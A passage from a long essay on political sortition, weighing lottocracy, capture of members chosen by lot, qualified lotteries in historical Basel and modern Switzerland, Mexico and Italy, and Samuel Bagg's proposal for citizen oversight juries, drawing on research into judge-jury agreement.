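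Niko Kolodny, the philosopher who reviewed Guerrero's book for Boston Review, expects political parties to return for a similar reason. A citizen who cares about all twenty of Guerrero's subjects can't follow twenty legislatures. She would want something like a party, an organisation that shared her priorities and put proposals to all the legislatures.

Landa and Pevnick conclude only that nobody has good grounds for ranking elections and lotteries on equality. This weakens one argument for choosing by lot but doesn't support elections. Their argument has little force against an oversight jury, because a company would rarely profit from changing a whole country's opinions to sway a dozen strangers on one narrow question.

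The philosopher Lachlan Umbers goes further and argues that elections are more equal than lotteries. In his doctoral thesis, *The Institutions of Democracy* (2017), he says that fairness calls for a lottery only when several people have roughly equal claims to something they can't share. In his view, nobody has a claim to rule over others and a fair election doesn't wrong the loser, so a state doesn't owe its citizens an equal chance of ruling. He also thinks that drawn members' power over others is unequal even though they hold it briefly and by luck. As a comparison, he imagines a society that picks one person at random each day to be another person's slave for that day, which he thinks would plainly offend against equality.

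Elected representatives have power over other people too, but Umbers thinks voters can regard them as delegates, much as a patient lets a doctor make medical decisions. A doctor assigned to the patient at random, over whom she had no control, would not be her delegate. Kolodny points out that at any given time, about 99.997% of citizens under Guerrero's system would not be serving and would have no direct influence over policy.

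Lottocrats reply that this makes elections look better than they are. Zakaras points out that citizens are equal as voters but not as candidates, because social and economic elites have an advantage when they run. Greene reports that Guerrero thinks a 12% lifetime chance of serving is a more meaningful say than a vanishingly small chance of deciding an election. Guerrero adds that people outside the legislatures could still protest, petition and organise. Kolodny finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Guerrero's theory, because if most people's opinions about policy come from ignorance or capture, members should ignore those opinions and listen only to what people report about their own lives.

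### Capture after the draw

Members chosen by lot owe nothing to donors, but they will need jobs when they leave. Landa and Pevnick describe a trade group that becomes known for giving former legislators lucrative positions. It never has to offer an explicit bribe, because sitting members can see the jobs their predecessors got. Elected members who want another term have to keep most voters reasonably content, but members chosen by lot know they will leave however they perform, and being chosen may be the best chance they ever have to make money from public office.

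The first of three protections that Landa and Pevnick consider is civic duty. Many members would no doubt behave well, but each would know that her honesty alone could not keep the system honest, and some would stand to gain a great deal by selling out.

Punishment is more reliable, but it affects who agrees to serve. If members face investigations and heavy penalties, cautious people will decline. Those who accept may be bolder, more eager for fame, or more confident in their abilities, even if they match the people they replace in age, sex and income. Landa and Pevnick say only experiments could show how large this effect is. Compulsory service would prevent the effect, but they think it would restrict freedom too much, and compare it to *The Hunger Games*.

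The last protection is that members resemble the public, so they might reject laws that most people would dislike. But unlike the public, members hold office, so they would all gain from voting themselves higher salaries and pensions, and each could help a special interest in the hope of a reward later.

Landa and Pevnick also worry about civil servants. New members know little about existing laws and must rely on officials or lobbyists to explain them. Officials who dislike a policy can delay it until the members leave. Longer terms would help, but would give lobbyists more time to build relationships with members.

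Umbers raised several of these doubts in *Against Lottocracy* (2018). According to Equality by Lot's *Umbers: Against Lottocracy* (2019), he thinks that inexperienced members would be easy to lobby, and that campaign-finance rules and compulsory voting could reduce elite influence without abolishing elections. He also thinks that economic elites are powerful enough that any government has to look after them to some extent. The blog's author replies that even if elections could be reformed and elites did have this power, a government chosen by lot could still be far more democratic than an elected one. The author treats the lobbying objection as a standard argument that already has replies. To prevent this lobbying, Guerrero relies on monitoring and on his bans on gifts and contact. Landa and Pevnick call it naive to expect such rules to block every subtle form of influence, and say that lottocrats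 would have to show that the rules work better under the lot than under elections.

Most of this also applies to an oversight jury. A company would need to win over only seven members of a panel of twelve, compared with 226 of Guerrero's 450, and a company that faced many such panels could build a reputation for generosity. The jury has some protection because it sits briefly and nobody knows in advance who will be on it. Dependence on staff is harder to fix, because a panel that meets for two weeks has to trust whoever chooses its witnesses and writes its briefing papers. The worry about salaries applies only to a legislature, since jurors can't vote themselves a pension.

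### The quality of decisions

Landa and Pevnick think that elections can also produce better-informed decisions. A citizen voting in a national referendum has little reason to study the question, because hers is only one vote among many. A legislator's vote counts for much more. This greater influence, which they call pivotality, gives her a reason to learn, whether she was elected or chosen by lot.

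But someone whose decisions matter also has more opportunity to profit from them. Landa and Pevnick argue that this influence is useful only when combined with accountability, and dangerous without it. A dictator is the extreme case. They also cite research that found people made more self-interested decisions when they had more influence but did not have to answer for it. Elected legislators and those drawn by lot both have a reason to learn, but only elected legislators also have a reason to use what they learn for their constituents. This argument would hold even if all citizens were equally competent.

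An obvious objection is that a single voter rarely decides an election and answers to nobody for the vote, so voters' judgement is a poor basis for disciplining politicians. Landa and Pevnick answer that voters can notice a policy's results without understanding the policy. Inattentive voters might even do better, since a politician judged by results has less reason to adopt popular but useless measures. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters punished incumbents for shark attacks, but Landa and Pevnick note that later studies cast serious doubt on that finding. Landa and Pevnick's answer seems stronger for the state of the economy than for harms that appear decades later, or that never appear because somebody prevented them. Guerrero's complaint about climate policy concerns harms of this kind.

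Greene, following Mill, defends competition on the grounds that a legislature without an organised opposition, including some members with a reason to obstruct, will drift into groupthink. She adds that a mass movement for reform would have no obvious way to change the direction of a lottocracy. Guerrero thinks that a single-issue legislature would give reasonable disagreements a better hearing than an election does, and that losers would accept their losses if they thought the system fair. Neither of Greene's points is a strong objection to an oversight jury, because opposing lawyers or experts can provide the opposition and a reform movement can take its demands to the elected legislature.

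Guerrero distinguishes moral accountability, which he values, from political accountability, which he thinks is worth little by itself. Greene replies that having to answer to voters often helps officials take their moral responsibilities seriously. Her objection applies to jurors too, since they never have to answer to voters, though a duty to publish their reasons might have some of the same effect.

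### Trusting a few on behalf of everyone

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving a panel drawn by lot the power to decide, even if its members are honest and well informed. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) examines the claim that such a panel is both a mirror of the public and a filter that improves the public's opinions. The members resemble everyone else before the panel meets, but then they hear evidence, argue, and often change their minds. This may improve their opinions, but it also means they no longer represent what the public thinks.

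Supporters might say the panel reaches the conclusion each citizen would have reached with the same information. Lafont replies that panels usually split. Members of the losing minority heard the same evidence and disagreed, so a citizen at home can't know which side she would have joined. If she reads the panel's materials to find out, she is trusting her own judgement and no longer needs to trust the panel.

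Lafont illustrates the danger with the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal for a commission that includes experts and ordinary citizens to oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians can't exploit public anger after a shocking crime. She thinks that bypassing the public leaves the issue unsettled and invites a backlash. She doubts that a demagogue could bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans firmly reject it.

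Some of those replying to Lafont would involve more people in deliberation. According to a summary of responses to her later book, *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the political theorist Mark Warren would hold many panels, so that people could follow the ones they cared about and trust the rest. James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, proposes a national holiday on which many panels would discuss the same issue. Lafont grants that random selection helps protect panels from politicians and organised interests. She wants minorities to use the panels' findings to challenge majority opinion, not to replace it.

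Lafont's objection is weaker against an oversight jury, because a jury doesn't need to mirror the public. A panel of twelve often wouldn't, since a group that makes up a tenth of the population would have no member on about 28% of such panels. Lafont notes that courts exclude jurors who are likely to be biased, which makes a jury less representative in order to make it fairer. But a panel that doesn't claim to represent the public has to be justified by the quality of its decisions, and she points out that experts would often decide better on a complex subject.

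### Smaller and weaker bodies

Most supporters of choosing by lot want to add bodies chosen this way to an elected government, not abolish elections. Landa and Pevnick think the problem is then how much power to give them. A chamber chosen by lot that was as powerful as the elected one would be equally worth capturing, while a weak one would change little. The political theorist John McCormick would let a body chosen by lot veto one act of Congress a year, but Congress could respond by splitting its programme into many small bills. Zakaras would let a chamber chosen by lot accept or reject every bill but not amend it. The elected chamber could then write bills that the other chamber's members thought only slightly better than existing law.

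Landa and Pevnick are more comfortable with randomly chosen panels that only advise. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens studies an issue and gives a nonbinding opinion, which can warn voters that special interests may have captured a policy. They think the public should treat such findings as useful but fallible, because a panel that everyone obeyed would be as tempting to corrupt as a legislature. Past panels may have seemed honest because people had little to gain by influencing them. The Citizens' Assembly in British Columbia could put a new voting system to a referendum, but Landa and Pevnick regard it as a special case because it was hard to predict who would win or lose from the change.

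The oversight juries that the political theorist Samuel Bagg favours would often face a company or official with a great deal to lose, so the British Columbia experience is weak evidence that they would stay honest. But their task is narrower than that of McCormick's or Zakaras's chamber, which matters for the objection from equality. Umbers distinguishes decisions about which rules a society should have, which every citizen has a claim to influence, from a jury's decision about how to apply them. Everyone, including the defendant, has already had a fair opportunity to influence the rules. An oversight jury that decides whether a company has broken a safety rule applies the law much as a court jury does. But if it decides how much risk the public should accept, it is making the rule, and people outside the panel can fairly ask why they had no say.

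## The view that lots should be drawn only among the qualified

Guerrero's legislatures and Bagg's oversight juries would give power to people with no special training. That is hard to defend for posts such as judge, professor or head of an electoral authority, because most adults could not do the work. The management scholar Margit Osterloh, the economist Bruno Frey and the sociologist Katja Rost recommend a qualified lottery for such posts, in which a committee screens candidates for competence before the draw.

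Osterloh and Frey (2019), in *Dealing With Randomness*, accept the old objection that a draw ignores skill, so they would restrict the pool to people qualified for the job. In a company, candidates for a top post would compete for places on a shortlist, and one of those on it would be chosen by lot. Osterloh and Frey expect this to reduce the influence of money, corruption and old boys' networks, and to attract better applicants, because outsiders would have a real chance and people who dislike competition would be more willing to come forward. If they are right about the applicants, the draw would weaken self-selection as well as favouritism, but they give no figures for the effect.

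Drawing lots among the qualified still sacrifices some ability, and how much depends on how well the committee can rank people. Suppose ten candidates apply and their ability follows a bell curve. One committee ranks them perfectly, while another makes judgements that correlate with true ability at 0.5, where 1 would be perfect and 0 worthless. The table shows how far above the average candidate the winner would be, in standard deviations (about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average).

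| Who gets the post | Perfect committee | Weaker committee |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked candidate | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| One drawn from the top three | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| One drawn from the top six | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| One drawn from all ten | 0 | 0 |

A draw among the top three gives up nearly a third of the advantage of appointing the top-ranked candidate, and a draw among the top six gives up about three-fifths. The weaker committee loses the same proportions of a smaller advantage. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues found the same ordering of ability in a laboratory test mainly about how leaders use their power.

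Frey, Osterloh and Rost (2023) argue in *The rationality of qualified lotteries* that drawing lots among qualified candidates can be rational for an institution, even though no single draw is based on reasons. They say it can reduce bias and increase diversity. They also think that uncertainty about the result has a strong disempowering effect, presumably because nobody can count on winning a post or promise one to a friend.

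### Good reasons and bad ones

Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, thinks lotteries have a "sanitizing effect" because they stop bad reasons from affecting a decision, according to a review of his 2011 book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A draw prevents bribes, party membership and family connections from improving a candidate's odds, but it also excludes good reasons for choosing someone, such as honesty and hard work. Stone therefore recommends a lottery only where the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

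Screening first makes that condition easier to meet. The committee applies the good reasons while they still clearly distinguish the candidates, for example by rejecting people who don't know the law. The remaining candidates differ less and are harder to compare, so connections are more likely to decide the choice among them. But some good reasons may emerge only at the end, for example if a final interview reveals that an able candidate is a bully.

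The balance is similar for character. In the earlier example of a screened pool, a draw among those who passed would appoint an unfit person 20% of the time. If a board made the final choice instead, and unfit candidates charmed it into picking each of them twice as readily as a fit one, the figure would rise to 33%. If the board saw through them and picked each of them only half as readily as a fit one, the figure would fall to 11%. Nobody can therefore recommend the draw without some idea of which kind of board a country or company has.

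In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone apply the argument to power-seekers. They write that under a lottery, people who want office for venal purposes "cannot obtain it more reliably than anyone else". This is true only among people in the pool, and they warn that if the pool consists of volunteers, a small group with unusual aims could still win far more than its share of places. They add that to prevent capture after the draw, winners would have to take office immediately, and somebody would have to control or monitor access to them.

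### Basel's selection from three

Basel used qualified lotteries for eighty years. In the early eighteenth century it was a self-governing city. Its councillors generally served for life, and when one died, the others usually elected his successor by open majority vote. Geweke and Rost (2025) report in *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* that by 1666 the Burckhardt family held three of the four most important political posts. Accusations of bribery were widespread.

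In 1688 the city introduced secret voting and began excluding a random third of the electors before each election, so that a candidate couldn't know whose vote was worth buying. Candidates responded by bribing more people. In 1714 a group of priests petitioned for the final choice to be made by lot, and the great council agreed in 1718, after irregularities in the election of two civil servants became public.

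Powerful families had also interfered in the appointment of professors. A law of 1718 introduced the *Wahl zu Dreyen*, or "selection from three", at the university. Berger and colleagues describe its rules. Candidates submitted proof of their qualifications to the university's governing body, which decided who was eligible. If two or three were eligible, a draw decided between them. If there were more, all the professors met and drew lots to divide themselves into three colleges. Each college proposed one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw chose among the three.

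For political offices, the city excluded between half and two-thirds of the eligible voters at random. The rest drew numbered ballots that split them into three groups. Each group elected one candidate to a shortlist, the Ternarium, and a draw among the three decided the winner. In 1740 the city raised the number of groups and candidates to six and called the longer list the Senarium. This system lasted until the French invasion of 1798.

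Such rules can weaken a dominant family's hold on office. Suppose a council has 54 voters, of whom 30 follow the family and 24 always unite against it. The family wins every ordinary majority vote. Under the rules of 1718, half of the voters drop out and the other 27 form three groups of nine. The family has a majority in any given group about 65% of the time. Since the final draw favours no group, the family's candidate also gets the office about 65% of the time, and its opponents' candidate gets it about 35% of the time. Bribery also becomes a worse investment. Each vote counts for more in a small group, but only one man in six ends up in the group whose candidate wins the draw, and nobody knows in advance who those men will be.

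The political version tested competence less than the university's did. Under the rules Geweke and Rost describe, candidates reached the shortlist by winning votes, and nobody examined their qualifications. The main requirement was experience on a lower council before joining a higher one.

### What the lottery changed

The best evidence on nepotism comes from Doehne and Rost (2026), in *Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest in the appointment of individuals*. They studied appointments to entry-level political office using data on 22,017 male citizens of Basel and the families they married into. They distinguished three kinds of family tie: being born into one of the right families, marrying into one, and being embedded among them. These ties became better predictors of who got an office as the citizenry grew, but they lost their importance under the qualified lottery.

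Rost, Doehne and Jonas Geweke had already studied Basel's higher offices in *Aleatoric Governance* (2023). Its subtitle refers to breaking the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that a small group ends up running every organisation. According to Geweke and Rost, the study indicated that Basel's drift towards oligarchy was reversible, although the lottery did not open office to a broader part of the population.

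Geweke and Rost then compared Basel with Zurich, a similar city that discussed lotteries but rejected them. They measured how concentrated power was by squaring each family's percentage share of a council's seats and adding up the squares. On Basel's secret council of thirteen, the city's effective government, thirteen different families would give a score of 769 on a scale that runs to 10,000. If one family had three seats and ten others had one each, the score would be 1,124. After 1718, power was consistently less concentrated on Basel's secret council than on Zurich's. About a decade later, the same became true of the small council, which had more members and ran daily business.

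The winners were mostly merchants. They displaced rentiers, a group that included military officers, lawyers and doctors as well as people living off property and investments. Craftsmen had no better chance of reaching the top than before. Geweke and Rost conclude that the lottery kept a balance among elite families and did not bring in groups that had been outside politics.

Two cities are a small sample, and Basel did not adopt the lottery at random. Basel had a powerful great council and a clergy that favoured reform, while Zurich's clergy backed the government. In 1713 Zurich also banned members of its small council from actively running a trading business, which may have discouraged merchants from entering politics there regardless of Basel's lottery. The finding about merchants is therefore less secure than the one about family ties.

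None of this measures character. Doehne and Rost studied who got into office, and a man without the right relatives could be as dishonest as one with them. The nearest thing to evidence about power-seekers is a remark by Geweke and Rost that fewer bureaucrats pursued a career in the state once the draw made promotion uncertain. Merchants had another source of income, which is a little like Plato's demand that rulers have a better life to return to. But they also had interests of their own. Trade taxes fell as merchants came to dominate the councils, which may have been good policy, self-interest or both.

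Some contemporaries thought the reform had made politics cleaner. Peter Ochs, a Basel politician of the 1790s, called the lottery "a dam against obvious bribery". Colonel Isaak Burckhardt, a rentier, complained that under it "neither the honest man nor the scholar has any advantage" over the merchants. He was not neutral, since his class had lost seats, but he had noticed the cost that Stone describes.

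There is no direct measure of competence either. Trade, revenue from trade taxes and infrastructure spending all grew faster in Basel than in Zurich after the reform, though Geweke and Rost advise caution about the infrastructure figures. These results are evidence against the fear that a partly random government would ruin the city. They don't show that the officials were more competent, because merchants of ordinary ability might also have favoured roads and low tariffs.

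### Switzerland's judges

Few organisations fill posts this way today. Osterloh and Frey mention the Coptic Church, which draws its pope from three candidates, and research funders in New Zealand and Germany that award some grants partly by lot. In November 2021, Switzerland voted on whether to extend the method to its federal judges.

Parliament elects these judges for six-year terms and divides the seats among the parties in proportion to their strength. Judges also pay part of their salary to their party. Bühlmann (2023) reports in *Nein zur «Lotterie», aber Anstoss für Reformdiskussionen zum Wahlverfahren für die Judikative* that GRECO, a European group of states against corruption, criticised all three practices in 2017 as harmful to judicial independence. According to the Swiss government's *Judge initiative*, supporters of the initiative also complained that people with no party had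 almost no chance of becoming judges. The industrialist Adrian Gasser led the campaign and reportedly spent about a million francs collecting signatures.

The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Bestimmung der Bundesrichterinnen und Bundesrichter im Losverfahren (Justiz-Initiative)»* (2021), the decree that put the question to voters, contains the wording. An expert commission would decide who entered the draw, using only objective criteria of professional and personal suitability. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, would elect the commission's members for a single twelve-year term, and they would have to be independent of the authorities and of political organisations. The draw would have to give the official languages fair representation. Judges could stay in office until five years after the normal retirement age, unless Parliament removed them for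 a serious breach of duty or lasting incapacity.

The text did not specify how many candidates the commission had to admit. If the commission had admitted only one person for each vacancy, the draw would have had no effect. If it had admitted everybody with a law degree and a clean record, a mediocre lawyer would have had the same chance of being drawn as an excellent one.

The government objected mainly that drawing lots was foreign to the Swiss political system. It added that judges chosen this way would have less democratic legitimacy, which could eventually reduce public trust in the courts, and that a draw could not guarantee a balance of sexes, regions or political values. Other opponents said the existing system worked, since no judge had ever failed to win re-election. That is weak evidence of independence, because judges who deferred to their parties would also keep their seats.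 However, former federal judges told the media that they had never felt under pressure.

No established party supported the initiative. The lower house of Parliament rejected it by 191 votes to 1 and the upper house by 44 to 0. Bühlmann notes that some lawyers and political scientists were surprisingly sympathetic, and that a few thought the initiative would pick abler judges than a vote in Parliament on candidates proposed by a committee of laypeople. In the referendum, 31.9% of voters said yes, and every canton said no. Swissinfo's *Reform of election system for Swiss top judges thrown out* reports that Gasser said he would try again because he had lacked the time to convince people.

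The vote was more about the draw than about the screening of candidates. According to Bühlmann, opponents distrusted the lot above all. During the debate, a parliamentary committee had proposed an expert body to help choose candidates without any draw. It withdrew the plan, but members of Parliament returned to the idea after the vote and also discussed abolishing the payments to parties. An expert body without a draw would improve the evidence about competence, but politicians would still make the final choice.

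### Mexico's electoral institute

Mexico held a draw in March 2023 to choose a new president and three other councillors for the National Electoral Institute, which runs the country's elections. No candidate had the required support of two-thirds of the Chamber of Deputies, so party leaders turned to the lot, according to Equality by Lot's *Electoral body members selected via sortition in Mexico* (2023). The immediate purpose was to end a deadlock, which has little to do with keeping bad people out of office.

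A Technical Evaluation Committee chose the twenty finalists for the draw (Cámara de Diputados, 2023), with a list of five for each post. Politicians also had some say in the lists. Electoral judges and members of the chamber's political coordination board met and asked that the list for president consist of women. Guadalupe Taddei Zavala's name was drawn from the fourth list, according to a bulletin from the Cámara de Diputados (2023), and she became president for nine years.

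Critics objected that Taddei was too close to the government. She had links to Morena, the ruling party, according to Mexico News Daily's *Chamber of Deputies resorts to lottery to elect new INE chief*. DT Next's *Mexico picks first woman to head electoral body amid political row* reported that she was related to some of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's political appointees, though he said he didn't know her personally. Maite Azuela, a member of the evaluation committee, had written a dissent saying that Taddei lacked autonomy, according to Radio Fórmula's *Diputados designan por insaculación a tres nuevos consejeros y presidenta del INE* (2023).

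Marko Cortés, who led the opposition National Action Party, acknowledged Taddei's experience in running elections but called the method a "severe blow to our democracy". His party's leader in the chamber had agreed to the method, as had the leaders of five other parties.

These links don't show that Taddei was unfit, and a fair draw gave her the same one-in-five chance as the other women on her list. The dispute was about whether she should have been on the list at all, which the draw could not settle. Vocero reported that López Obrador defended her selection by saying that a committee had examined her, a lottery had then picked her, and nothing could be more transparent. He was right about the lottery, but the public had to rely on the committee for the earlier decision about who went on the list.

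The two-thirds rule had also screened candidates, since it favoured people whom rival parties could accept. Using a draw whenever the parties disagree weakens that screen. A party that likes three of the five names on a list has a 60% chance of getting one of them from the draw, so it has less reason to compromise on somebody else. The draw may therefore produce more deadlocks.

### Italy's council of magistrates

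Italy's constitutional referendum of 2026 was about drawing lots from a different kind of pool. The Superior Council of the Magistracy decides on the appointment and promotion of judges and prosecutors, and magistrates had long elected most of its members. The government said it wanted to break the hold of the *correnti*, the organised factions that competed in those elections. It proposed separate councils for judges and prosecutors, with the seats filled by lot.

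The magistrates' seats would be filled by lot from among the magistrates, who normally enter the profession by competitive examination. The seats reserved for law professors and experienced lawyers would be filled by lot from a list compiled by Parliament. The magistrates' association objected that its members would lose the right to pick their own representatives. Critics also pointed out that the two draws were unequal, because a parliamentary majority could influence the list of professors and lawyers, but nobody could influence the pool of magistrates in the same way.

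The draw among magistrates comes closest to removing ambition from the process. Candidates don't have to put themselves forward, and no committee picks a handful of names shortly before the draw, when everyone knows which post is at stake. However, it screens candidates much less strictly. Passing an examination at the start of a career shows that somebody knew the law then, but it is weak evidence that they can run a council or resist pressure from colleagues twenty years later.

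### Who writes the shortlist

The Swiss and Mexican cases share a weakness that Basel's rules partly avoided. If the final choice is random, anyone who wants to control an appointment will try to control the list. A patron who gets one friend onto a list of five has a 20% chance of getting a friend appointed, and one who fills the list with friends is certain to succeed. In Florence, according to Geweke and Rost, lotteries rotated power among elite families until the Medici captured the system in the mid-fifteenth century. The Medici did so largely through the officials who decided whose names went into the bags.

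A captured list may be harder to challenge than a captured appointment, because a minister whose allies chose all five finalists can attribute the result to the draw, while one who appoints a crony directly has to defend the choice. Publishing the full shortlist, with the reasons for including each name, would give critics something to examine. Azuela's dissent did this for one candidate in Mexico.

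Basel also used chance to decide who wrote the list. Random exclusion and random grouping meant that even a family with a majority could not be sure of filling every place. The Swiss initiative relied on a single long term, so that members of its commission would not have to worry about reappointment. But the government would still have elected them, and twelve years is long enough for candidates and their friends to get to know them. A larger shortlist would reduce the value of each place on it, but the people chosen would be less able on average, as the table of ten candidates shows. A vetted list of experts for posts overseeing AI would need similar protection from the companies under review.

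Even an honest committee can choose only among the people who apply. In Switzerland and Mexico, candidates would still have had to apply, so the draw would not have reached able people who never thought of seeking the job. A draw may change who applies, as it seems to have done in Basel, but it isn't certain that the change would be for the better. A one-in-three chance could attract people who dislike campaigning, as Osterloh and Frey hope. It could equally deter a good candidate with a secure job and a reputation to protect, while someone who badly wanted power kept applying until they were drawn.

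## The view that lot suits narrow oversight tasks

A qualified lottery needs a committee to decide who is good enough for the draw. The political theorist Samuel Bagg would avoid the need for a committee by giving people drawn by lot a task that most adults can already do. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), he argues that they should check particular decisions by officials rather than write laws. Elected and appointed officials would go on making policy.

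He thinks this is closer to what lotteries were mostly for. He argues that the draw kept powerful factions from taking over a public process in Athens, in the Italian republics and in English jury trials, and that it mattered much less whether the people chosen resembled the public.

### Training and the people who give it

Bagg accepts that most people can handle complex political questions in the right setting, but he objects that lawmaking takes too long to learn. Lawmaking has no fixed boundaries, since members must first decide which problems to take up, and money they spend on one problem is not available for another. Even the most gifted people, he says, would need years of training to form their own opinion on everything a legislature considers.

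Suppose that people with no background in finance have three months to decide whether banks should hold more capital. The staff who train them choose the reading, invite the economists and explain which proposals are realistic, and the members can't easily tell what the staff have left out. Bagg calls such staff facilitators, and he expects banks and other interests to try hard to win them over. Professional regulators who depend on an industry for information already tend to favour it, often without meaning to.

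Longer terms would cause other problems, because members would have time to form factions, build careers and absorb the outlook of the people around them. Guerrero's answer is to give each legislature a single subject. Bagg replies that much of politics is about dividing limited resources between subjects, so facilitators would have to settle some of the most important questions in private before the legislatures met. Political parties settle these questions in an elected system, but they do so partly in public. Bagg prefers a chamber like Zakaras's, which could only accept or reject bills, but he expects its members to take their cues from the parties.

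### What the draw removes

Bagg argues that an oversight body drawn by lot would have three advantages over an appointed or elected one. The first is that its membership would be hard to influence. A company can lobby the minister who appoints a regulator or pay for a candidate's campaign, but it could influence a draw only by rigging it, which is hard when the procedure is simple and public.

The members also have no career in government to protect. A regulator may hope for a well-paid job in the industry she regulates, or may win promotion by doing favours for influential people. Somebody who serves for two weeks and then goes back to driving a bus has little to gain from either. A company could still offer cash or make threats, but Bagg thinks the police can deal with those more easily than with an unspoken hope of a job.

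Finally, the members do not share the habits of a political class. Politicians and senior officials know more than other people, but they also pay more attention to expert opinion and party advantage and identify more strongly with their opinions, so new information is less likely to change their minds. Bagg thinks these habits usually do no harm and often help, but they become a problem when the experts are overconfident or everyone in government has the same blind spot.

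None of these advantages depends on power-seekers having bad characters. An ordinary person who became a regulator would get the same job offers and work with the same colleagues. Bagg's argument would therefore hold even if people who seek power were as honest as everybody else. But jurors can have conflicts of interest too, for example if they work for a supplier of the company under review, so a court would have to question jurors and exclude some of them.

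### How an oversight jury would work

Bagg proposes a citizen oversight jury. A group with legal standing could appeal to a jury against an official ruling, or the law could send every ruling above a certain size to one automatically. Officials would draw jurors from the population and require them to serve for the whole case, which would last a few days or at most a few weeks. Compulsory service is meant to stop self-selection from distorting the jury.

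The jurors would decide only whether the challengers had shown that officials favoured a private interest over a defined public one. The law would set this question in advance and state how strong the proof had to be. Jurors would learn about the case mainly from advocates for each side, who would present the evidence. They would know that these advocates were partisan, but could mistake a biased facilitator for a neutral one. If the challengers succeeded, the jury might be able to cancel the ruling, or only to refer it to judges, experts or legislators for review. Bagg hopes that the prospect of a jury would make some officials more careful.

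He mentions defence contracts as a possible use. In an invented example of the jurors' task, a ministry buys patrol boats for $900 million from a company that bid $80 million more than its rival. The contract is large enough to trigger a review. The challengers' advocate shows that two officials were discussing jobs with the winning company while they scored the bids. The ministry's advocate replies that the more expensive boats need less maintenance and that the officials had declared the discussions.

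For defence contracts, Bagg suggests that the law might require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the winner actively manipulated the decision. Jurors who strongly suspected manipulation but weren't sure would have to let the contract stand. For a large merger, he suggests a looser test requiring challengers to show only some harm to the public interest, which could include a dangerous concentration of economic power. A jury applying that test to the patrol boat contract could cancel it because of the price alone.

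The strict test has a drawback that Bagg does not discuss. If officials chose the more expensive boats because everyone in their circle admires the company, nobody manipulated them, and the jury must approve the contract. Jurors from outside that circle might see the prejudice but be unable to act on it. The looser test lets them act, but it also requires them to decide what the public interest is, which is closer to making policy. Bagg answers that people can often recognise a decision that harms the public without knowing which decision would be best. For example, they can be sure that an auction of broadcasting rights should not involve bribes, even if they don't know how to design the auction.

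### How often judges and juries agree

Trial juries provide the best available evidence on whether people drawn by lot can do this kind of work. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges to record how they would have decided the cases their juries were hearing. Across 3,576 criminal trials, judge and jury agreed 78% of the time. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the study on 318 trials held in four American courts in 2000 and 2001 and found 75% agreement.

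The evidence in each case accounts for less of this agreement than the figures suggest, because judges and juries both convict most defendants and would often agree by chance. In the older study, judges would have convicted 83% of the time and juries convicted 67% of the time, if hung juries are split evenly between the two verdicts. A judge and jury who convicted at those rates but ignored the evidence would agree in 0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33 of cases, or about 61%. The same calculation for the newer study also gives 61%, but in both studies juries agreed with judges clearly more often than that. Agreement also varied by city, from 89% in Phoenix to 64% in Washington, DC.

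When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In both studies, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted in 19% of trials, while the reverse happened in only 3% of the older trials and 6% of the newer ones. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to juries wanting stronger evidence before they convict. Kalven and Zeisel also thought that close cases "liberated" jurors to follow values outside the law, an idea revisited in *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010). An oversight jury might likewise clear officials whom a judge would condemn, or let its feelings about a company decide a close case. But in civil trials, which are more like a merger review, disagreements were split fairly evenly between the two sides, and judges and juries agreed in 78% of Kalven and Zeisel's cases, according to *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025).

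Bagg's design also relies on jurors applying the standard of proof the law sets. Rita James Simon and Linda Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express two standards as probabilities. Judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at 89% and the ordinary civil standard at 61%, while jurors put them at 79% and 77%. If jurors treat the two as nearly the same in practice, a legislature that sets a strict test for contracts and a loose one for mergers may find that jurors apply much the same test to both. But 25 jurors is a small group, and people may apply a standard better than they can put a number on it. Real juries also acquit more readily than judges, which is hard to explain if jurors think 79% certainty is enough to convict.

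### Technically complex cases

A jury that reviews a merger or a contract will hear difficult evidence. If jurors often failed to understand such evidence, they should disagree with judges more in complicated trials. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of cases where the judge thought the evidence simple and 81% where the judge thought it moderately complex. They agreed in only seven of the 13 cases where the judge thought it highly complex, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. The trials were also all criminal, and few are likely to have depended on economics or engineering.

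Hans describes a review by Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, of thirteen long or technical trials, about matters such as trade secrets in chemistry, polluted groundwater, asbestos, junk bonds and competition between companies. Lempert rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. The jurors often didn't understand all the science but usually understood enough to decide sensibly. These ratings are one scholar's judgement of a few cases, but the cases involved the kind of complex evidence that is relevant here.

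Where verdicts were weaker, Lempert put much of the blame on lawyers and judges. In the asbestos trial, an expert for the plaintiffs said their lung disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that it doesn't progress equally in everyone, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as though he would become as ill as the worst affected. In the groundwater trial, jurors asked what a question on the verdict form meant, got a confusing explanation and misread the question. Their answers contradicted each other, and the decision was overturned.

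Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues studied fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may ask witnesses questions. Jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only about 6% were about the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about what had caused the harm. This supports Vidmar's conclusion in *Expert evidence, the adversary system, and the jury* (2005) that jurors do not automatically defer to experts. Bagg cites Vidmar's work in reply to people who think jurors can't assess expert testimony.

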